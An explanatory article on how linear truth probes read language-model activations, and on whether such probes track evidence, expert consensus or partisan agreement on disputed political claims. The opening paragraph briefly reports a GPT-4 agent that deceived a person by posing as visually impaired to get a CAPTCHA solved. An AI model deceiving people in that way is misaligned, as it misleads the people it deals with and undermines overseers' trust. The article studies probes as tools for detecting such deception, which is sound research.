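# Do truth probes in language models track facts or partisan agreement on disputed claims?

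## What a truth probe is and why disputed claims are a hard case

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement and returns a score for how likely the statement is to be true. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large neural networks that continue text. The probe is a separate, much simpler program that researchers train afterwards on statements they have labelled true or false. People want such probes because a model may output a false statement even when its internal numbers mark it as false. This could happen when the model repeats a user's mistake, plays a role or lies. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites OpenAI's account of a GPT-4 agent that posed as a visually impaired human to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, while its private notes included a plan to make up an excuse.

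Researchers have mostly fitted these probes on statements that nobody disputes. The score's meaning is much less clear for claims that divide people along political lines, and understanding why requires some background on what happens inside the model.

### How a sentence becomes activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fairly small open model that Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) focus on in *Persona Perspectives*, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

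These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. A mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a small feed-forward network (the "MLP") transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither step replaces the vector; each adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

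$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. So the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given layer and token are the activations that a truth probe usually reads.

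Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "Paris is in France" the vector at "Paris" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. By "France", or the full stop after it, attention could have combined the whole claim in one vector, so this is the natural place for a probe.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. For example, after the prompt "New Orleans is in", a good model should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). To write a whole answer, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

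### What training rewards

Language models are trained in two phases. In the first, pretraining, developers show the model the beginning of a passage, have it predict the next token, and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. They repeat this over a large part of the internet, and nobody marks which passages are true. A model that does well at this task can continue both an encyclopedia article and a rant on a conspiracy forum. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pretrained model can simulate either a climate scientist or a conspiracy theorist who calls climate change a hoax. Such a character is called a persona. It has its own beliefs, and the model adopts it because of a prompt or further training.

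Post-training narrows the model's range of personas, with the aim of making a helpful, harmless and honest assistant the default. Developers train the model on examples of following instructions, have people rate its responses, and adjust it to produce more of what the raters prefer. Herrmann and Levinstein say this makes the model better at telling users what they want to hear. The model can still take on other personas when prompted.

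A language model might keep track of what is true because doing so helps it predict text. Some sceptics argue that a system whose only job is to predict sequences cannot know anything, but Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses the goal of training with the means a system finds for reaching it. Evolution similarly selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth, at least in some domains some of the time.

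That argument seems right and is a good reason to look for truth in a model's activations, but it applies equally well to other properties. Much political text comes from people with a side, and a model can better predict what comes next if it represents which side the writer is on. So there is about as much reason to expect the activations to encode party as truth.

### What a probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term "probe" for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which measure it without affecting it. The researcher trains the probe separately and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

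A linear probe is a simple classifier. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing weights that give high scores to statements labeled true and low scores to statements labeled false. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends only on how far a statement's vector extends in that direction. This is called the truth direction.

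This method assumes that models represent concepts as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, that some concepts are represented this way, and substantial evidence against the strong version, that all of them are.

A truth probe takes only the vector as input, not the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. But a typical brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, as Keller and Eisenmann note, whereas a researcher with an open model can read every activation exactly.

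A truth probe's weak point is its labels, because any property that lines up with them would work equally well for fitting the probe's weights. Barez and colleagues stress that even an accurate probe shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses that property to produce its answer.

The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a standard way of doing so, called P(True). The researcher puts the statement into a multiple-choice question, with A for correct and B for incorrect, and divides the probability that the model gives to "A" by the total for "A" and "B". The result is a number between 0 and 1, just like a probe's score, but it comes from the far end of the model. It depends on every layer, and on whatever post-training or the current persona has done to the model's way of answering. A probe at a middle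 layer takes its reading before the later layers have done their work. (It does not escape the prompt or post-training altogether, since both also affect the middle layers.)

A probe's score and the model's answer can disagree. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a model that answers wrongly may still have the right information, because its middle layers may separate true statements from false ones while later layers still produce a falsehood. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, also note that a model's predictions do not always match its internal encoding. Probes are attractive because of this mismatch, but the mismatch alone does not show that the probe's score is what the model "really thinks". An atlas can settle which of the two is right about the location of Paris, but trusting the probe over the answer on a politically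 disputed claim requires an argument about what the probe measures.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gets 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements backwards. Suppose a probe scores three true statements at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones at 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

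AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe could score every disputed claim below 0.5, including the true ones, and still get a perfect 1. Someone also has to label the test statements true or false. If Democrats accept all the true statements in a test and reject all the false ones, a probe that tracks only agreement with Democrats will also get a perfect 1.

### Two statements and five candidates

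Nobody disputes the claim "Paris is in France", unlike "human activity is the main cause of recent global warming". Geographers, Democrats and Republicans all accept the Paris claim, and it matches maps and nearly every text that mentions the matter. A high score is therefore expected whether the probe tracks geographic fact, expert opinion, either party's views or what most texts say.

The warming claim is different because the public is divided on it by party, even though the science is not in doubt. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), almost all climate scientists say that the planet is warming and that human activity is mostly responsible. Among the American public, 75% of Democrats and Democratic leaners share that view, compared with 21% of Republicans and Republican leaners. Another 37% of Republicans and Republican leaners attribute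 the warming to natural patterns. The gap between the parties has been at least 46 percentage points in every Pew survey on the question since 2016.

Now suppose that a truth probe gives the warming claim a high score. That is the correct verdict, but what was the probe reading? There are at least five candidates:

- Evidence is what the available observations, measurements and records support, whoever accepts it.
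- Expert consensus is what most qualified specialists accept.
- Corpus slant is the tendency of a model's training text to assert one political side's claims more often, or more approvingly, than the other's.
- Partisan agreement is how well a statement fits the views of one political side, whatever its truth.
- Familiarity, or likelihood, is how probable the wording is according to the model.

Nearly all of these would raise the score for the warming claim. The evidence supports the claim, experts accept it, Democrats agree with it, its wording is ordinary, and the training text may well assert it more often than deny it. A high score therefore counts against almost no explanation except that the probe tracks agreement with Republicans.

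Even the finer distinctions here matter, because expert consensus usually follows the evidence but not always. Victorian physicians widely blamed bad air for cholera, and a probe that followed the consensus of their day would have scored that theory as true. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that coincide with truth on any usable set of training statements, because such a set has to stick to settled facts.

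A truth probe could also plausibly be tracking the slant of the training corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that researchers have found in language models as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. The majority is right about the capital of France, but when two political camps write at length about a claim and contradict each other, the majority view could depend on which camp wrote more of the training text.

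Partisan agreement is different from corpus slant, since a model could represent what conservatives typically say even if conservative sources made up a small part of its training text. It is also different from truth, since a claim that a party endorses can be true. Kozlowski and colleagues sort disputed statements by which side they expect to endorse them, and treat the sorting as a guess about endorsement, with no bearing on which statements are true.

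The more familiar statement can even be the false one. Given "The city of Paris is not in", the model that Marks and Tegmark examined assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", which makes the sentence false. Something similar may happen with political falsehoods. "Vaccines cause autism" must occur very often in training text, but a good share of those occurrences presumably come from people quoting it to deny it, so the sentence would be familiar even though much of the text around it doesn't assert it.

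A probe can follow more than one of the five properties at once. Its score is a weighted sum, so if a model represents several of these properties as directions, each contributes in proportion to its overlap with the probe's direction. A truth direction could point mostly towards what the evidence supports and still lean somewhat towards one party. The lean would be invisible on "Paris is in France", but it would raise or lower the score on the warming claim, and we could not tell by how much from the score alone.

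## How truth probes are built and which statements they learn from

To build a truth probe, a researcher chooses labelled statements, picks a token and layer to record activations from, fits a classifier, and tests it on a topic not covered by the training statements. Nothing in this procedure refers to politics, so any political lean has to come from the model or the choice of statements.

### Choosing the statements

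Much later work builds on the dataset from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). The dataset has 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell filled in templates from reference tables. A row of the elements table gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a number from another row makes it false. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 facts that either person questioned.

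Marks and Tegmark applied this caution as a rule, requiring every statement in their main datasets to be simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous. They wanted to study how models represent truth without testing how much the models know, so they used only statements that the models very likely understand. Their basic datasets are listed below.

- City statements have the form "The city of Baghdad is in China", for cities of more than 500,000 people. Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise a probe could have done well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.
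- Translation statements have the form "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false, since it means "chair"). Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed ambiguous words by hand.
- Number comparisons have the form "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They cover every ordered pair of numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, leaving out multiples of ten, which makes 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements. There are as many again with "smaller".

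Other sets insert "not" into the city and translation statements, or join two city statements with "and" or "or".

Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on three messier sets of statements from earlier research. The most varied is a set of 4,450 common claims. GPT-3 wrote the claims, and people labelled each one true, false or neither. Marks and Tegmark kept only claims that the labellers agreed were true or agreed were false. These claims are less uniform than statements built from a template, and some of the labels are arguable. One claim labelled true is that tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. But keeping only claims with agreed labels removes any that divided the labellers, and those matter most for political disputes.

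A further set uses 10,000 passages that a LLaMA model wrote instead of factual statements. Each passage ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, so a probe fitted on them learns to tell likely text from unlikely text. This probe can do well on the translation statements, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. It does worse than chance on sets like the negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89 because the likely ending is usually false. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes often succeed where this one fails, so they must detect something besides how likely the text is.

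### Choosing the token and the layer

Researchers usually read the activations at the statement's last token, but the choice of layer is less obvious. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in each of two 32-layer models and got their best results at layer 20 in one and layer 16 in the other.

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose where to read the model's activations. They gave the model two city statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for it to label. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. They copied activation vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. Copying the vector at the city's name had a large effect, as expected. So did copying the vectors at the end of the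 statement, including the one at the full stop, which suggests that the model stores a summary of the whole claim there. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, they took their readings at the full stop in layer 15.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a quicker method, picking the layer where the distance between true and false statements is largest relative to the spread within each group.

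### Fitting a direction from labels

Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, but most later probes are linear. The standard way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the score is

$$p = \sigma\big(w^\top(h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

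where $h$ is the statement's activation vector, $\mu$ is the average vector over the training statements, and $w$ is the truth direction. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A computer then searches for the $w$ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the label on statement $i$ is "true" and 0 if it is "false". A confident wrong score adds a lot to this total, and a confident right score adds almost nothing.

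Marks and Tegmark's alternative, the mass-mean probe, needs no search. It takes the average vector of the true statements, $\mu^+$, subtracts the average vector of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and uses the difference as the direction:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-, \qquad p_{\mathrm{mm}}(x)=\sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector after subtracting the overall average. When the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark add a correction:

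$$p_{\mathrm{mm}}^{\mathrm{iid}}(x)=\sigma(\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the true and false groups, so it records how statements vary for reasons other than their truth.

In a made-up two-dimensional example of the correction, truth moves a statement's vector to the right, along (1, 0), while sentence length moves it diagonally, along (1, 1). A long false statement then also ends up further to the right, so the plain difference of means may misclassify it as true. The corrected probe scores statements along roughly (1, −1), where length doesn't affect the score. It classifies better, but its direction is no longer the one along which truth moves the vector. The same is true of logistic regression, which is why Marks and Tegmark prefer the uncorrected difference as a guess at how the model represents truth.

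Marks and Tegmark tested this guess by adding the direction to the activations of false statements and checking whether the model then labelled them TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model becomes as confident as it is about actual true statements. With directions fitted on city statements and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for the mass-mean direction and 0.33 for logistic regression. But a mass-mean direction fitted only on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though it classified truth poorly, so a direction can change a model's labels without being a direction for truth. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this happened because they ran the test on translation statements, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide.

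### Fitting a direction without labels

All of these methods need labels, but people disagree about how to label a disputed claim. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The researcher takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes two versions of each, one with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and one with "No" ($x^-$). The next step is to subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" vector from all the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word is there. The probe $p$ then has to minimise the average over all questions of

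$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two scores towards 0. Neither term depends on which answer is correct. The loss also does not determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the better accuracy on each test set, so a CCS probe's accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

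CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. Some questions, such as whether a film review was positive, had little to do with facts about the world.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on plain factual statements and their negations, using a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Despite the subtraction step, the probes had usually just learned to detect negation. At the last layer, they gave an average score of 0.97 to statements without "not" and 0.04 to statements with it, which satisfies both terms of the loss almost perfectly. A probe for what Democrats accept would also satisfy both terms on any question where Democrats accept one answer and reject the other. So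 although CCS removes the need for labels on disputed claims, it doesn't ensure that the direction it finds is related to truth.

### Held-out topics and negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. With Llama 2 7B, the better of their two models, accuracy averaged 83% at the best layer, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. They suspect that the model's training text contained more information about cities.

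Two checks suggest that probes detect a pattern already in the model. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, the probe could fit only 62.5% of its own training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. When Bao and colleagues replaced a model's weights with random numbers, the AUROC of their probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Some probes also transfer well between topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on number comparisons, and in their two larger models these probes classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

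Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe often misclassifies statements containing the word "not". Their versions classified 81–83% of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. When they added "not" to such statements, which reverses the correct label, accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting some property that goes along with truth in the training statements, rather than truth itself.

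A year later, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). As Poulis and colleagues describe it, true and false statements differ along two directions. The general truth direction, $t_G$, separates them whether or not they contain a negation. The polarity-dependent direction, $t_P$, separates affirmative statements correctly and negated ones the wrong way round. Leaving out everything else that affects the activations, we can write the idea as

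$$h \approx \mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau\,s\,t_P$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $s$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The two directions span a plane, the two-dimensional truth subspace.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction $t_G+t_P$. When it meets a negated statement, its score (before the squeezing function) is

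$$(t_G+t_P)^\top(\tau\,t_G-\tau\,t_P)=\tau\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the sign flips for negated statements, so the probe labels true ones false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training data may have helped so little because their 550 negations were only about 3% of the training set.

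Work since 2025 has shown that the problem also depends on the layer and the model. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but up to layer 10 their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, $t_G$ became dominant and the same kind of probe worked well on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a general feature of how models represent truth.

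The choice of layer cannot fully explain the failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their readings from the last few layers, where the problem should have gone away. Bao and colleagues think the model matters more. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, worked on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six with the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. But they counted a probe as working if its AUROC was above 0.5, which only means it did better than chance. They also probed Llama 3.1 8B at around layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so a later layer might have given a better result. Still, the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found now looks avoidable with a capable model, a suitable layer and enough negated training statements.

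### Other forms, harder tasks and instructions

Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on single statements work on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes did better than chance at both, although "or" was harder than "and" on several topics. In a practical test, the model answered each trivia question 20 times, and about 55% of all the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. This makes it a useful filter, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

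Probes are less accurate when the false statements are ones the model might produce itself. Many of the false statements in Azaria and Mitchell's data are silly, such as a zebra that flies. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original results and then tried harder material. They asked each model the same trivia questions ten times, kept the questions it got right about half the time, and trained and tested probes on those answers. Average accuracy was only 56–59%. The two models were small and old by today's standards, and the selection was deliberately harsh. But a model may also answer inconsistently on disputed claims if its training text contains confident statements of both answers.

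Training on more varied data may help probes carry over to new tasks. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a single boundary between true and false may exist across tasks. According to Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on one task did not carry over well in those experiments, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets did better.

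Poulis and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by changing how many steps it takes to check a statement. They kept the subject the same: which cities are in which countries. Probes trained on simple city statements worked on negations and on pairs of statements joined by "and", but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the two-city version of this task got an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on the five-city version got 0.82. So the model's activations did contain information about the right answer, but along a different direction. The same thing happened with arithmetic as the number of operations grew.

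The truth direction a probe learns also depends on the instructions in the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Adding the question sometimes helped probes transfer to other kinds of statements. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple city statements without it, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. All four models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

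These results make it hard to say that a model has a single truth direction. A researcher working with statements about cities can try several layers and prompts and keep whichever gives the right answers. Different choices could also produce different scores for a disputed claim, but the researcher would have no agreed answers to use in choosing between them.

### How much of the data is political

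Almost none of the training statements are politically disputed. The templates for cities, translations, numbers, elements, animals, inventions and companies don't mention parties, politicians or policies. The closest to a political dispute is one of Marks and Tegmark's examples of a true statement, "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", which the Russian government has denied since it annexed Crimea in 2014. It seems to have been included by accident. The label comes from a public database of place names, and one such statement among more than a thousand would hardly affect a probe.

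Political statements are harder to count in the larger test sets. Marks and Tegmark warn that some of the statements are controversial, but they don't say how many are political. Bao and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Two of those subjects, US foreign policy and high-school government and politics, account for 100 of the 2,850 questions. These 100 questions have textbook answers, so they test knowledge of politics more than claims on which the parties disagree.

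Disputed claims are missing from the training statements because each statement needs a true or false label. Levinstein and Herrmann, for example, consider the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment too debatable to label. Some contested questions, such as what caused recent global warming, have well-supported answers, but a rule against controversial statements excludes them too.

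Servedio and colleagues warn that a probe could pick up a model's ideological biases, but their trivia questions cannot test for this. Researchers found the problem with negation because adding "not" to a sentence is easy and always reverses its label. To detect partisan bias in the same way, they would need both true and false statements that appeal to each side, which these datasets were not designed to provide.

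## What counts as the right answer on a disputed claim

Before researchers can test a probe for partisan bias, someone has to label the disputed statements true or false so that the probe can be scored against those labels. For political claims, the labels could come from journalists, scientists, economists or crowds of ordinary people. Any of these groups might lean to one side, and some disputed statements have no right label.

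### Three kinds of dispute

Some claims divide voters even though the evidence settles them. The cause of recent global warming is one example. Inflation under President Ronald Reagan is another. It fell a great deal, but many Democrats told pollsters it had risen.

On other claims, experts are divided. These include Levinstein and Herrmann's minimum-wage example and the claim that immigration lowers the wages of native-born workers who did not finish high school. Economists have argued for decades about how the arrival of a large number of Cubans in 1980 affected wages in Miami. David Card found almost no effect, while George Borjas later found a steep drop in the wages of high-school dropouts. Such claims presumably have a true answer, but nobody can yet label them true or false with confidence.

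Value judgements, such as "abortion is morally wrong" and "the rich should pay more tax", have no agreed truth value. Philosophers disagree about whether they can be true or false. Even if they can, no accepted method shows which are true, so a label would mostly record the labeller's own values.

Many political sentences are mixtures. "We should raise the minimum wage" depends both on a forecast about jobs and on how one weighs higher pay for some workers against lost jobs for others. An economist who knew the forecast for certain still couldn't mark the sentence true or false. (The same goes for many of the paired left- and right-leaning policy statements that researchers use to measure a model's politics.)

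### Fact-checkers' verdicts

PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, provides a large, ready-made set of answers. Its journalists rate public claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". DeVerna, Yan and colleagues collected 24,611 of these verdicts, dating from 2007 to October 2024, for *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025).

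A truth probe needs two labels, but PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) used 17,856 PolitiFact claims by public figures, of which about 20% were rated "Half True", meaning partly accurate but missing important details or context. When the paper reduced the scale to two labels, it counted these claims as true, which made 53% of the whole set true. Counting them as false would have made it 33%.

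Fact-checkers also disagree with each other. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three experienced fact-checkers to research 207 news articles, most of which Facebook's algorithms had picked out as possibly misleading or widely shared. The fact-checkers labeled each article true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.38. Their separate numerical accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones.

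Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, reached a much more positive conclusion. They found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, another US fact-checker, had checked. The two gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them. Lee and colleagues reviewed the other 228 and judged only one to be a real contradiction. In 98 cases the rating scales differed, in 57 the claims were not quite the same, and in 59 the two organisations had focused on different things. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise "False", while PolitiFact rated a similar claim "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

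The organisations rarely contradict each other outright, but an answer key needs stronger agreement than that. A researcher fits a probe to sentences and labels without the articles that explain the labels, so differences of focus and scale still add noise. The organisations also check few of the same claims, about 6.5% of each one's total. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, similarly found that only one in ten statements had been checked by both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods but, according to Lee and colleagues, less well on ambiguous statements. Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt, which fits the distinction between kinds of dispute.

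There is little sign of party bias in which members of Congress PolitiFact checked from 2018 to 2021. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted its checks of every member in those years, including the many it never checked. After adjusting for prominence and other factors, the study estimated that Republicans received 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.16. Congressional leaders received about two more a year than other members. The study doesn't cover presidents or test whether PolitiFact rates the two parties' statements by the same standard.

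Conservative critics point to more recent counts. The Daily Signal counted 68 PolitiFact checks of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of 2025. PolitiFact says it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. According to NewsBusters' *Zero Lies!* (2026), PolitiFact rated Republican officials "Mostly False" or worse in 22 of 32 checks in the first quarter of 2026, and Democratic officials in none of 11.

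We can't tell from these counts whether PolitiFact is biased, because they would look the same if Republican officials had made more false statements that quarter. Either way, they show a problem for probes. Suppose a researcher treats "Half True" and above as true and fits a probe to NewsBusters' 43 verdicts. A probe that scored every Democrat's statement as true and every Republican's as false, regardless of the facts, would match 33 of them, or 77%.

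There is little evidence on the ratings themselves. *FACTors* (2025), a dataset of fact-checks from many organisations, scores their reports with a language model trained to detect political bias. It reports that more organisations leaned left than right, though a significant number leaned right, and describes the scores as "not decisive". I would put little weight on them, since a report can sound partisan even when its verdict is correct.

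A probe may also score low against this key because the model doesn't know the facts. DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models for PolitiFact's labels on the claims. Without web search or other help, standard models had macro F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The best scores rose to about 0.9 when the models also received summaries of PolitiFact's articles, including the verdicts. The models are now old, but the problem remains for any claim about an obscure vote or budget line, because a probe can't find an answer in the activations if the model never learned it.

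### Scientific assessments and surveys of economists

For some questions, a scientific body has already reviewed the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, has hundreds of scientists assess the published research, and member governments approve the summary line by line. The scientists write a joint text instead of rating claims separately, so their agreement can't be measured with kappa the way fact-checkers' agreement can. The closest substitute is to count the published papers that dispute a claim. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) examined a random sample of 3,000 climate papers and found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming.

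Scientists in the United States lean left. In a 2009 Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 55% called themselves Democrats and 6% Republicans. That could affect which questions they study and how they word their conclusions. But the governments that approve the IPCC's summaries include major oil exporters, which have no obvious reason to accept an exaggeration. The bigger risk for an answer key is probably the choice of topics. A key built only from assessments of climate change and vaccines would contain mostly truths that Democrats accept more readily than Republicans do, even if every label were right.

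Economics could provide true claims that are awkward for the left. The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks a panel of about 40 leading economists whether they agree with statements about policy. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found broad consensus among them, particularly on questions with a large literature, and no sign of liberal and conservative camps. An analysis of newer data on a personal blog, pstblog (2016), found a similar pattern, with the average answer 0.63 points from the consensus on a five-point scale.

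A panel of 40 may not represent the profession, though. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, on the blog Bet On It, objects that the panel's organiser apparently chose its members himself, and cites a broader survey in which 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage. Democratic and Republican voters in that survey gave very different answers to some questions. Another post on the blog, *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, reports the organiser's reply that there is no public data on the panel members' politics, so outsiders can't check whether the panel is balanced.

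Both findings could be right, since economists may agree on well-studied questions and split on others. This suggests using the panel only where nearly all its members give the same answer, and only for statements about a policy's effects. Economists' answers about whether to raise the minimum wage, for example, also depend on their values.

### Politically balanced crowds

One way to address the worry that experts lean left is to ask equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Allen and colleagues had 1,128 Americans rate the headlines and opening sentences of articles that their fact-checkers had researched, then averaged the ratings within politically balanced groups. With 26 people per article and the publisher's name visible, the average rating predicted, with an AUROC of 0.86, whether most fact-checkers had called an article true. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans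 did, but a crowd of only Democrats did not predict the fact-checkers' verdicts significantly better than a balanced one.

That is impressive for people who did no research. But the fact-checkers' verdicts were the standard of success, so the result can't show that the crowd would correct a bias in those verdicts. The crowd also did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers, where a second opinion would be most useful. Its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.78 on those articles, compared with at least 0.90 on the rest.

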